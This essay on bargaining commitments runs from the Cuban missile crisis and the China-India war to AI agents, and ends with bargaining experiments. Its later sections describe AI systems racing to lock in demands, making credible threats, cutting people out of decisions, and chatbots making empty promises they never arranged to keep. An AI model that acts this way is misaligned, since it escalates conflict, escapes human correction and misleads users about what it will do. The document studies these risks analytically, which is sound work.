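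Both governments soon knew about the U-2, and Robert Kennedy used it that evening to argue that time was short. The danger from B-59 could not have persuaded either government to concede, because neither knew how serious it was. It therefore created a risk of disaster without providing the leverage that is supposed to make brinkmanship worth trying.

The Soviet forces also had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Allison writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that the local commander could have launched them without further codes or orders from Moscow, and that an American invasion would probably have led him to do so. The United States had scheduled an air strike and invasion for the third week of the confrontation, and would have attacked without knowing the likely response.

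### Kennedy's odds

Writers on the Cuban missile crisis often repeat that Kennedy put the odds of disaster "between 1 out of 3 and even". Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, took the figure from Sorensen's 1965 Kennedy biography. Sorensen wrote that these were the odds, as they seemed to Kennedy during the crisis, that the Soviets would go all the way to war. The Harvard Gazette (2007) instead credited the range to historians looking back. The figure is one man's estimate, which he mentioned afterwards to an aide, and later writers who repeat it add no evidence of their own.

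The figure is also hard to reconcile with Kennedy's choices. By the critical-risk formula, a one in three risk of disaster is worth running only if the loss from disaster is less than twice the gain from winning, with both measured against giving in. At even odds, the loss must be smaller than the gain. Allison thought a war might have killed 100 million Americans and over 100 million Russians. Kennedy may have reached a high total risk through steps that each looked small, or expected that giving in over Cuba would lead to a worse crisis over Berlin. He may also have meant the risk of any war with the Soviet Union, even a limited one, or have been expressing how frightened he had been.

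Allison argues that nothing learned since has lowered the estimated odds of war. The evidence about the tactical weapons and B-59 supports him, because Kennedy did not know about either danger. But Kennedy also could not tell how anxious Khrushchev was to find a way out, and historians now know how far Kennedy was willing to go to provide one, both of which count against Allison's view.

### The war between China and India

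During the missile crisis, China and India were at war over their Himalayan border. Baliga and Sjöström treat this war as a collision of commitments, relying on two historians of the conflict.

Steven Hoffmann describes the border dispute between India and China as a spiral with its own momentum. The two countries had never jointly marked the border, so patrols competing for ground were bound to clash. India hardened its position after a major incident near the Aksai Chin, a plateau at the western end of the frontier. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru set up military outposts in the disputed areas under the forward policy. John Garver thinks Nehru might never have adopted the policy if China had offered him a few face-saving concessions on Tibetan autonomy, which he could have used against his critics at home.

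If Garver is right, Nehru was bound by what he would lose by retreating, and China could have reduced that loss with little sacrifice before India built the outposts. Chinese forces could see the outposts, so India's commitment was not hidden. India's mistake was to expect China to tolerate them.

However, China seems to have chosen the war deliberately, in response to a commitment by India that was hard to revoke, so calling it a collision of irrevocable commitments goes too far. China launched a large offensive on 20 October 1962, after months in which it could have continued to protest or negotiate. A month later it declared a ceasefire and withdrew from much of the ground it had taken. A government that could stop and pull back after winning was also physically able to hold back before attacking.

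The stakes were also far lower than in Cuba, since neither country had nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders may well have preferred a short war to accepting the Indian outposts. If so, the dispute was not a game of Chicken for them, and it is weak evidence of how often two sides collide when both fear disaster more than surrender.

### Do public threats bind leaders?

Kennedy and Nehru both seem to have been bound by what people would think of them if they backed down. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon gave the name "audience costs" to this kind of revoking cost, the political damage a leader suffers for failing to carry out a threat. According to Reiter, Fearon's model implied that a threat is more believable when backing down would do more damage. Fearon expected this damage to be greater for democratic leaders, so he concluded that they could make more credible threats and communicate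 more clearly with one another, which might help explain why democracies rarely fight each other.

In 1997 Fearon compared this with sinking costs, another way of showing resolve. A government sinks costs when it spends money, for example on a new base, that it won't get back whether or not it later fights. It ties its hands by doing something that will hurt it only if it backs down. Fearon argued that leaders should generally prefer to tie their hands where they can, even though this locks them in and makes war more likely.

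In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that left them no way out, because they considered such threats imprudent. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's earlier words. They also cared about national honour whether or not the leader had made a threat. Authoritarian governments facing a democracy did not interpret its threats the way the theory assumes.

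The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012), after examining a dozen crises between great powers and finding little evidence that the mechanism had been crucial in any of them. Outside the Cold War, Alexis Tsipras broke almost all of his "red lines" on Greece's debt in July 2015 and still won an election that September. In a note on Reiter's book, Gleditsch calls it a red flag if researchers cannot find clear cases in which the public punished a leader for breaking a commitment.

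Fearon's supporters reasonably reply that if leaders are punished for backing down, they will avoid making threats they may not want to carry out, so historians will seldom see the punishment happen. Kennedy, for example, did not openly accept the missiles in Cuba, so nobody found out what would have happened to him if he had. The lack of punished leaders is therefore weak evidence that the punishment would be mild, though it also cannot show that it would be severe.

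The secret Jupiter deal is better evidence, because it reveals what Kennedy feared. He was willing to make the concession but took great care to hide it, so he must have thought that being seen to make it would do harm. The reason Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin was the damage to NATO, not the reaction of American voters. The deal also shows that the prospect of such harm may constrain leaders only weakly, since it kept Kennedy from trading openly but not from trading in secret.

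### The case that leaders keep their hands untied

Reiter goes further than the critics of audience costs, arguing that states avoid every method of binding themselves that Schelling described, because each one takes away their ability to stay out of "the wrong war". The worse a war would be, the more a government values that ability. Leaders therefore accept threats that are less believable, or sink costs instead. When they tie their hands, they tie them as loosely as they think they can.

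The book covers several kinds of commitment:

- No alliance treaty since 1945 compels a member to fight. The wording always lets a signatory stay out of a war without clearly breaking the treaty.
- Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all tried to appear mad enough to start a catastrophic war, and none of them gained by it.
- Crises have almost never escalated to war by inadvertence since 1945. In the few cases where this happened, as Reiter reports in the chapter *Brinkmanship*, nobody had been raising the risk on purpose to make a threat more credible.

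One objection is that brinkmanship may work so well that the target gives in before an accident can happen. Reiter tests this by searching two data sets, which cover all coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states, for concessions caused by fear of uncontrolled escalation. He finds none, "with the partial exception of the Cuban Missile Crisis". The American decision to fight in Vietnam is another exception to his general argument. Lyndon Johnson believed in 1964 that an alliance treaty obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam, although he and other presidents often used loopholes in the same treaty to avoid other conflicts.

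Reiter thought that events up to the summer of 2025 fit the pattern. Clashes between India and Pakistan stopped well short of a major war. Iran struck an American base that it knew was protected by missile defences instead of attacking more vulnerable warships, and the United States limited its attacks on Iran. He concludes that when all sides want peace, they can secure it. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* also holds that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and cites American restraint after the loss of the U-2.

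Some of the evidence from Cuba supports Reiter's claim that states do not deliberately lose control of events. Kennedy chose the quarantine over an air strike, left himself a choice of what to do next, and secretly made a concession. Neither side made an irrevocable commitment. The claim therefore seems well supported, at least for the crises described here.

Reiter's claim that crises carry only trivial risks is harder to accept. A government can try to keep control and fail. Garbuz and Grechko shot down the U-2 without orders, and Savitsky was out of contact with the leaders whose restraint was supposed to keep the peace. Reiter's data sets also contain only attempts at coercion, so they omit challenges that governments never made because they feared where those challenges might lead. Schelling's devices were mostly meant to deter such challenges. The Cuban crisis, the partial exception,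 matters too, because a nuclear war in that crisis would have done the most to prove Reiter wrong.

### Near misses and luck

Many other scholars have read the same events as a lucky escape. An analysis from the United States Institute of Peace criticises the standard models of the missile crisis for leaving out unforeseen incidents that upset Kennedy's and Khrushchev's calculations. Michael Dobbs, whose research the National Security Archive published, sees the crisis as showing the limits of crisis management. Sorensen, who was present for much of the decision-making, instead credited Kennedy's skill.

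Hellman, an engineer who writes on nuclear risk, compares the years without nuclear war to tosses of a weighted coin that have all come up tails. An observer can't tell from the results alone how heavily the coin is weighted, but can learn more by watching how it falls. If it fell straight onto tails every time, heads (nuclear war) is probably very unlikely. If it sometimes teetered on its edge first, heads is more likely than the results suggest. Hellman thinks the coin clearly teetered in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

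It is hard to judge how close the crisis came to war. If the U-2 and B-59 incidents each had a 5% chance of leading to war, the combined risk on 27 October was nearly 10%. If each had a 0.5% chance, it was about 1%. One argument for a higher estimate is that a blocked stairway and a calm officer prevented an attack by B-59. An argument for a lower one is that the captain, even in a panic, still needed his superior and the crew to go along, and that even a nuclear attack on a destroyer might not have led to all-out war. Historians can establish what happened on the conning tower much more easily than how often it would have ended differently.

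*What Are the Odds* (2018) distinguishes between nuclear war that follows directly from a crisis and nuclear war that begins with an accident or a misperception. Only some routes to war involve a collision between commitments. If Savitsky had fired, the war would have started because he misread a signal, although the blockade that put the warships there was part of Kennedy's effort to enforce his demand.

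### What so few cases can say about a collision rate

The table shows how likely a run of crises with no disaster would be if every serious crisis carried the same chance of disaster and the crises didn't affect one another. The 4% rate comes from Slantchev's crisis game, and the one-third rate is the lower end of Kennedy's range.

| Risk of disaster per crisis | No disaster in 5 crises | In 10 crises | In 20 crises |
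|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 4% | 82% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| One third | 13% | 1.7% | 0.03% |

If the Cold War contained about ten crises as serious as Berlin and Cuba, the absence of nuclear war makes it very unlikely that a typical one carried a one-in-three risk of nuclear war, though Cuba alone might have. With any risk up to about 26% per crisis, there is at least a one-in-twenty chance that all ten would end without nuclear war. The record is therefore little use for choosing between a risk of 0.28% and one of 4%, although the second is about 14 times as high.

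Even these limits imply too much certainty. Historians disagree on which crises to count, and including every minor confrontation makes the average crisis look safer. Leaders also learned from one crisis to the next. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up a direct communications link in 1963 because messages had taken so long during the missile crisis. And if a nuclear war had killed most of the people who might have studied it, few would be left to examine the record, so anyone who does examine it is more likely to find a history without such a war.

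None of these crises put two irrevocable commitments against each other, so the record doesn't show what happens when both sides are bound. It does suggest that leaders very rarely bind themselves completely when doing so could lead to nuclear war, and the model of irrevocable commitment predicts the same thing. If disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and commitment is reliable and carries almost no penalty of its own, each side in the symmetric equilibrium commits in about one crisis in 200, and both do so in about one in 40,000. Reiter's view that leaders refuse to give up control predicts almost the same history, and a few dozen crises are too few to show which explanation is right.

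The record also reflects the technology of the period. Reiter limits most of his claims to the years after 1945, partly because aerial reconnaissance and electronic communications had by then made inadvertent escalation less likely. Kennedy had a week to deliberate before he announced his demand, and nearly another week before he needed an answer. Opponents who have only minutes to look for a way out may not find one as often as these leaders did.

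## Speed: binding oneself before the other side's commitment is seen

The risk of collision depends on how fast each side commits relative to how fast it can verify what the other has done, so having only minutes to decide is most dangerous when learning of the other side's commitment takes longer. In October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, but Kennedy took a week to settle on his demand. If both leaders had bound themselves within minutes, the same messages would have come too late.

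The following model is an illustration, not a published result. Two sides each want the whole of a surplus. Each commits to that demand after a random wait, which is exponentially distributed with mean 1/λ. A side that has not yet committed is therefore just as likely to do so in the next minute however long it has already waited. When one side commits, the other sees this after a verification delay, d, and gives way if it has not yet committed itself.

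Once one side has committed, the other may still commit unknowingly for a period of d. The chance that it gets through this period without committing is exp(−λd), so the collision probability is

1 − exp(−λd).

| Average wait before committing | Verification delay | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 days | 9.5% |
| 1 day | 1 minute | 0.07% |
| 1 hour | 1 minute | 1.7% |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 63% |
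| 1 second | 1 minute | almost 100% |
| 1 second | 0.01 second | 1% |

The first row could describe Schelling's bargainers, whose letters take three days to arrive. The risk of collision depends only on the ratio of the delay to the average wait before committing, so two programs that commit after one second on average and verify in a hundredth of a second are as safe as two people who commit after 100 minutes on average and verify in one minute.

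The model is greatly simplified in that commitments are free and always bind, both sides demand everything, and both face the same delay. Its most serious omission is that real agents choose when to commit.

### When agents choose how fast to commit

Suppose that verification takes a minute and each side waits an hour on average before committing. Each wins 49% of the time, and they collide in the remaining 1.7% of disputes. If A cuts its average wait to one second while B's stays at an hour, A wins 98% of the time and the collision rate is still about 1.7%. A gains nearly the whole surplus at almost no extra risk because B usually sees A's commitment before making its own.

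If B also cuts its wait to one second, the two sides collide almost every time. With a disaster loss of L = 2, two slow sides expect about 0.46 each. When a fast side faces a slow one, the fast side expects 0.95 and the slow side expects slightly less than zero. Two fast sides expect −2 each. Choosing a speed is therefore another game of Chicken. If neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, then in the mixed equilibrium each chooses the fast speed about 20% of the time, and they collide in 5.6% of disputes.

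Agents may also decide from moment to moment. Suppose that each side can commit once per verification delay, after it has seen everything the other did in earlier rounds. A side that always waits gets 0, since the other commits sooner or later. In the symmetric equilibrium, committing must therefore be worth 0 as well. If p is the chance that the other side commits in the same round, this means

(1 − p) − pL = 0, so p = 1/(1 + L).

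The chance that the contest ends in a collision is then 1/(1 + 2L), the same as in the earlier brinkmanship calculation. With L = 9, each side commits in 10% of rounds and 5.3% of contests end in a collision. This chance does not depend on the delay. A contest lasts about five rounds on average whether a round takes a minute or a hundredth of a second, so faster verification makes any collision happen sooner without making it less likely.

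This version assumes that neither side loses anything by waiting and that the dispute cannot end until somebody commits. It also has equilibria in which one side always commits at once and the other always waits, so they never collide. Still, the calculation suggests that faster verification makes agents safer only if something else limits how fast they commit, such as the need for a person's approval or the time needed to work out a demand.

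### Software as a commitment device

Schelling's negotiators bound themselves with laws, bets and promises to union members, which took time to arrange and often left a way out. A software agent might bind itself by changing its own program, or by handing a negotiation to another program that it cannot call back. Either step could take less than a second and cost almost nothing. In the earlier calculations of how cost and reliability affect collisions, neither side could see the other's attempt to commit in time to react. Very fast commitment would make that assumption realistic even where the two sides can communicate.

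An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs contesting a resource. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands, which add up to 120%, before either sees the other's.

One of the agenda's examples of a credible commitment is a subagent bound to instructions that outsiders can audit. An audit makes the commitment easier to believe but takes time. If each AI locks in its demand after ten minutes on average and an audit takes one minute, the model above gives a collision probability of 9.5%.

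An AI could demand 60% but include an escape clause that cancels the demand if it finds that the other AI has already made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would solve the problem, because each AI may expect the other to exploit the clause by asking for more. If A's demand lapses whenever it meets an incompatible one, B can lock in a demand for 90% and leave A with 10%. If A's demand for 60% were unconditional, B could get at most 40%. Both AIs therefore have a reason to leave the clause out.

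Conditional commitments are more useful in other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by cheating no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that an unconditional promise by one side cannot lead to mutual cooperation there, but promises to cooperate only if the other does can make it stable. Such promises require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or their source code. The paper warns that this may be impractical, and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

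### Programs that read each other

Publishing source code might seem to remove the delay. In an "open-source game", each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it acts. Until recently, researchers had studied such programs mostly in theory, but *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes how language models can now write them.

However, each player must still choose a program before seeing the other's choice. Suppose A submits a program that demands 60% whatever it reads, and B submits one that gives way to stubborn opponents. A's program gets 60% and B's gets 40%. B would have done no better with a stubborn program of its own, because two stubborn programs collide. This is Chicken again, except that the players now commit when they submit their code, before the programs can read each other.

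Reading a program also doesn't guarantee understanding it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the most successful entries ignored it. Better tools can determine how small programs will behave towards each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of the outcome for every pairing of eight short programs. People wrote some of the proofs, and a system built on language models wrote others. Proving how two large language models would behave towards each other is much harder.

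### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A negotiator could deposit money in such a contract, which would destroy the deposit if the negotiator accepted less than 60%. This works like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, but there is no third party the other side could pay to release the negotiator. The deposit is only a revoking cost, so a negotiator who would lose more than the deposit from an impasse can back down.

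*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when self-interested programs use these systems. A user's commitment takes effect once a computer called a block producer adds it to the ledger. The block producer can see pending commitments, simulate their results and insert its own just ahead of them, a practice known as front-running. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to try to jam the network so that others' commitments don't get through. In a commitment race, either method could put a slower agent ahead of a faster one.

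Sun and colleagues describe two ways to give others confidence in a commitment, each of which can lengthen the verification delay. An agent can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the program it promised to run. In 2023, this made small neural networks such as GPT-2 take 10 to 20 times as long to produce an answer. If an agent decides in one second and needs another ten to prove it, its opponent may have bound itself before the proof arrives. The alternative is to trust the agent provisionally, monitor it and penalise it for cheating, which is faster but gives less certainty. Sun and colleagues warn that this works poorly when an agent can occasionally gain far more by cheating than it would lose in penalties.

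### A warning about agents that can bind themselves

Commitment can also help agents cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI could promise to erase private information after using it, whereas a person cannot forget at will. The paper calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it also makes threats credible. A ransomware gang, for instance, would collect more if it could bind itself to restore the victim's files after payment.

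Rigid and mistaken commitments are another concern in the report. Some commitments are credible only to the extent that nobody can intervene, so a government or company that wants to be believed has a reason to remove people from the decision. If several parties do this, their commitments may be incompatible. In a network of many agents, a few commitments could also trigger others and spread the damage.

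Hammond and colleagues give two historical examples. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. The second example is Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, which the report describes as automatic and largely irrevocable. According to Hoffman, Perimeter left the final step to duty officers, so it supports the warning less well than the report suggests. The loss of the British plane better shows how little a human override may achieve at machine speed, but it was an error by one system and did not involve two sides with conflicting commitments.

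### What agents could use in 2026

Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents with commitment powers were not yet widespread. The main exception is blockchain trading. Sun and colleagues had already described programs using smart contracts there in 2023, with up to billions of dollars at stake. For other agents, the available devices were mostly those people use. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments, legal contracts and assurance contracts, which typically take effect only if enough other parties join. It suggests that devices for AI agents could simply connect them to these existing arrangements.

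Chatbots often promise to do things they have not arranged to do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent the next morning. Without tools or information about their own limitations, four small open models made false or empty promises in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a larger commercial model, did so in 4.4%, although it also judged its own replies. Even models with a scheduling tool sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. The models were responding to requests for help, not bargaining, but their failures show why another party cannot treat an agent's words as binding.

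Two systems from autumn 2026 try to provide something firmer. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes that an agent's operator lock up a bond before the agent acts. If the agent damages a database, for example, the system first tries to repair it, then pays for any remaining damage from the bond. Other parties have a set period to dispute a claim. In simulated failures, the system roughly halved uncompensated harm compared with permission checks and local repairs alone, but an escrow account held by a single trusted company covered losses equally well. The developers had deployed the system only on a public test network. The bond makes an operator pay for harm up to a fixed amount, but it does not hold an agent to a bargaining demand.

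The other system comes closer to an irrevocable commitment. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, observe that written instructions cannot force an agent to comply. Their system therefore places the agent inside a protected program called the Airlock, which is the agent's only route to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock blocks the action if the proof fails.

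In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to arrange a trip. The AI may spend up to €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock blocks the AI from booking a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission, and from sending the passport elsewhere in response to a fraudulent email. It holds a €300 fee and releases it once the AI proves it has finished the work.

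A clause in such a contract could presumably forbid an agent from accepting less than 60% in a negotiation. Before two parties sign the same contract, each can check which software the Airlock is running, so it knows what will bind the other. But Ciliberto and colleagues develop the system for one agent under one contract. If two companies used separate contracts to bind their agents to a 60% minimum, the agents would reach an impasse even if the Airlocks enforced both contracts perfectly. The contracts in the paper expire at a deadline, so the companies could try again later if the surplus was still there.

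### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that advanced AI systems might rush to bind themselves before thinking carefully. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. He calls these agents consequentialists, a narrower use of the word than is common in philosophy. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and it gives in to credible threats unless it cares more about the effect on its reputation. The first agent to commit can therefore dictate terms to the others.

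Kokotajlo counts a commitment as "first" if the other agent learns of it before deciding, even if it is made later by the clock. Each agent learns about the others in its own order while making its own decisions, and it submits to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it decides. Suppose A will choose its demand on Monday and B will bind itself to 60% on Friday. If A can predict B's decision by studying B's program, A may settle for 40% on Monday. B has then moved first in Kokotajlo's sense, although it commits four days after A chooses.

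Being able to predict an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage. In the model, A has a negative verification delay, because it learns of B's commitment before B makes it. A and B do not collide, but A, the better predictor, gets the smaller share. A could avoid this by binding itself before it studies B. If B reasons the same way, both commit without knowing what the other will do, and a collision becomes possible again.

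In a commitment race, all the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early. Kokotajlo uses this to answer the objection that advanced AIs would be too clever to make foolish commitments. They might eventually be that clever, but the race gives them a reason to commit while they still know too little.

Another objection is that people seldom ruin each other with threats, so AIs might not either. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. Others may also find an AI's commitment easier to believe, and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may restrain AIs less, partly because an AI may not believe there are other powerful agents around it who would bully it if it showed weakness. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight destructive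 wars, especially where no government can stop them.

Parts of this reply are speculative. An AI that can change its own code still has to show others that it has done so and cannot undo the change. The argument also depends heavily on how AIs respond to threats. Kokotajlo refused to comply when a friend committed to making him lose a board game if he made a certain move. If most agents refused in this way, they would gain little by rushing to make threats. Kokotajlo does not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he isn't certain the problem is big, though he thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

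### When two standards of fairness collide

Even a commitment that seems sensible, such as refusing to give in to bullies, can lead to conflict, because agents may disagree about what counts as bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each bind themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war.

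The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain. The two solutions are the same when the players divide money that each values in proportion to the amount, but can differ otherwise.

Suppose that two players divide a resource and get nothing without a deal. Player 2's payoff, u2, equals its share. Player 1's payoff, u1, is the square root of its share, so a quarter of the resource is worth half as much to it as the whole. The best possible deals then satisfy

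u2 = 1 − u1².

The Nash solution maximises u1(1 − u1²), which gives u1 = 1/√3, or 0.577, and u2 = 0.667. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the players equal payoffs, because each could get at most 1. Solving u = 1 − u² gives 0.618 for each. The table adds an equal split of the resource, which people might also consider fair.

| Standard | Player 1's share | Player 2's share | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
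|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Equal split | 50% | 50% | 0.707 | 0.500 |

If player 1 insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky payoff of 0.618 and player 2 on its Nash payoff of 0.667, they demand 38.2% and 66.7% of the resource. These demands total 104.9%, so no deal can satisfy both. Player 1 could settle the dispute by accepting a payoff 0.041 lower, or player 2 by accepting one 0.049 lower. If neither can back down, both get nothing.

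If the standards were reversed, there would be no conflict, because player 1 would ask for 33.3% and player 2 for 61.8%, leaving almost 5% of the resource unclaimed. Conflict is more likely if agents tend to prefer the standard that favours them, but even two agents that choose a standard on principle could end up making incompatible demands.

Neither player in this example is greedy, and each could defend its demand with a respectable theory. Fast communication when they meet would not help, because they bound themselves years earlier. They would have needed to learn of each other's standard before adopting their own, or to allow for some reasonable disagreement.

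### Is there really a hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that advanced agents, such as an artificial superintelligence (ASI), don't need to rush. The post considers agents that never meet or exchange messages and learn about each other only by running simulations. Such an agent can think for as long as it likes before it looks at its opponent. It has to commit before it reads the other's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for others to simulate, but neither deadline is urgent.

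On this view, both agents should think carefully, commit without looking at the other's commitment, and choose moderate demands. The post also proposes a rule to keep small misjudgements from becoming disasters. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The destruction stops when each side has 47%, so together they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

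The extra punishment is meant to discourage greed. If each side destroyed only what the other took above 49%, one side could demand 70% without additional risk. It would keep 49% if the other side resisted and get 70% if the other asked for only 30%.

The rule works well only when the demands are nearly compatible. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, both sides demand 60%, so the rule would leave each with 20% of the resource and destroy the rest. If both demanded two thirds, nothing would be left. The post predicts that superintelligent agents will guess each other's demands accurately enough to avoid such large overlaps.

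An agent that refuses to look at the other side's commitment gains the same advantage as Schelling's party who cannot receive messages, but the advantage disappears when both sides refuse. Neither can then adjust to the other, and they avoid a collision only if their demands happen to be compatible. More time to think may help them choose moderate demands, but they could still choose different standards of fairness.

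A commenter on the post replied that looking at the other side's commitment need not be so dangerous, because an agent can refuse an unfair demand even from an opponent that can no longer back down. Refusing punishes the opponent's earlier decision to bind itself. For example, if an agent accepts a demand for 60% only four times in five, the opponent gets an average of 48%, less than the 50% it would get from an equal split. This policy deters only opponents that anticipate it, and each refusal harms both sides.

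The post's author then found what he called a potentially fatal flaw in his own argument. An agent could make an exception and yield to any opponent that bound itself before learning about the exception. Yielding to such opponents avoids a damaging fight and seems not to encourage more of them, since they committed without knowing they would be rewarded. But if many agents make this exception, an opponent that binds itself early and in ignorance does best after all. The author had earlier put the chance that his solution worked at 75%, but after finding the flaw he wrote that commitment races "may remain a serious problem". He still thought his rule could limit the damage from a small overlap.

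The objection is also weaker for agents that meet in ordinary time. An AI bidding for a contract cannot choose when a rival announces its position, and it may lose the contract by thinking for too long. The Center on Long-Term Risk is also concerned that, before AIs become wise enough to handle these problems, early AIs or the people directing them might hastily make crude commitments that bind their more capable successors.

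## Experiments with people and with language models

Theorists usually assume that players care only about their own payoffs, and some predict that two such players will often collide if they give up little by binding themselves. Economists have tested this kind of reasoning in laboratories with real money and real ways for people to bind themselves, and people have asked for much less than the theory predicts. Researchers have also tested language models, but mostly without giving them any way to bind themselves.

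### Students who could bind themselves

Chlaß and Miettinen recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and had pairs of them divide €12 in whole euros. Player A proposed a division, and player B could accept or refuse it. If they failed to agree, A got €2 and B got nothing. The students kept the same role for 16 rounds but had a new partner each time, and after every round they saw what their partner had done.

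There were three versions of the game, each played by 96 students:

- No commitment. B privately set the lowest offer they would accept, and A made a proposal without seeing it.
- One-sided commitment. B first chose a minimum share and could not accept less. A saw this minimum before making a proposal.
- Two-sided commitment. A and B chose binding minimums at the same moment. If the two added up to more than €12, there was an impasse. Otherwise both saw the minimums, and A made a proposal.

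Commitments were free, never failed and could not be revoked. An impasse left each player with the least they could reasonably have accepted, so the disaster loss L was zero.

If both players were selfish, A would take everything in the version without commitment. If only B could commit, B would demand €10, because A would get no more than €2 by refusing. In the two-sided version, A would gain nothing by committing, because A makes the final proposal and can wait to see B's minimum before claiming the rest. B would expect this and again demand €10.

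| | No commitment | Only B can commit | Both can commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted payoffs (A, B) | €12, €0 | €2, €10 | €2, €10 |
| Average payoffs in late rounds (A, B) | €5.90, €3.60 | €5.70, €5.90 | about €6 each |
| Agreement in late rounds | about 75% | about 97% | nearly 100% |

The last row is worked out from the estimated payoffs, since a pair shares €12 if it agrees and €2 if it does not.

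No B player committed to €10. The most common commitment was €6, an equal split. When only B could commit, about a fifth of B players asked for more than half, and their partners gradually became more willing to give in. When both could commit, nearly everyone in both roles was asking for €5 or €6 by the last rounds.

The students agreed more often when they could commit, although the theory predicted that commitment would change who got the money but not how often pairs agreed. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Chlaß and Miettinen published in January 2026, reports late-round efficiency of almost 100% in both versions of the game with commitment. Without commitment, A players became greedier with experience, and about a quarter of pairs still failed to agree near the end.

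Students needed practice to do this well. The payoff trends imply that roughly a third of pairs failed to agree in the first round of the two-sided version. Agreement then rose by about two percentage points per round. Governments in a crisis don't get 15 practice rounds, so the first-round figure may be the better guide to how often inexperienced players reach an impasse.

### Why they asked for so little

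Chlaß and Miettinen consider several explanations, including a dislike of unequal outcomes. That dislike doesn't by itself explain why A players without commitment were much greedier than B players when only B could commit, because the two positions mirror each other.

Another possibility is that people make mistakes, but less often when they stand to lose more. This could explain the moderate demands when only B could commit. It also implies that A would commit to less than B in the two-sided version, because A does better by waiting, but the two roles' commitments were indistinguishable in the final round.

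Chlaß and Miettinen think two other explanations fit better. The first is reciprocity. In their model, a player whose partner has ruled out an equal share becomes spiteful and counts a fraction of the partner's gain as a loss. The model fits the data well when that fraction is two thirds.

- If B commits to €7, A can accept €5. A's spite reduces the value of this to about €0.33, so A prefers an impasse, which is worth €2.
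- If A instead offers B €4 and keeps €8, accepting is worth −€1.33 to B. Refusing is also worth −€1.33, because A would still get €2. B is therefore just willing to accept.

The same degree of spite therefore limits B to an equal split but lets A keep €8. The difference comes entirely from the €2 that A receives after an impasse. If an impasse left both players with nothing, then under the model, either could claim up to €7.20. Repeating the experiment with equal impasse payoffs would be a good test of this explanation.

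The second explanation is a concern for equal opportunity. Without commitment, A can choose among about a dozen payoffs, while B can only accept or refuse. If people think the player with less choice deserves compensation, B will be more willing to refuse a small offer. When both commit to €6, each has the same two outcomes, an equal split or an impasse, so neither has a reason to feel disadvantaged. The students also answered a questionnaire about moral reasoning, and those who tended to argue from equal rights behaved more as this explanation predicts. This correlation doesn't show that their moral views caused their choices.

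### Was the equal split too obvious?

An equal split of €12 is easy to find, which may have helped the students coordinate. But coordination cannot fully explain their moderate demands, because most B players still asked for about half when only B could commit. In that case, A saw B's minimum before making a proposal, so B did not need to guess what A would do. The B players may have thought an equal split was fair, or feared that A would refuse a larger demand.

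B made greedy commitments less often when A could commit too. This may have been because B risked an impasse, or because the equal split was an obvious point to agree on. All three versions of the experiment allowed an equal split, so the results can't separate these explanations.

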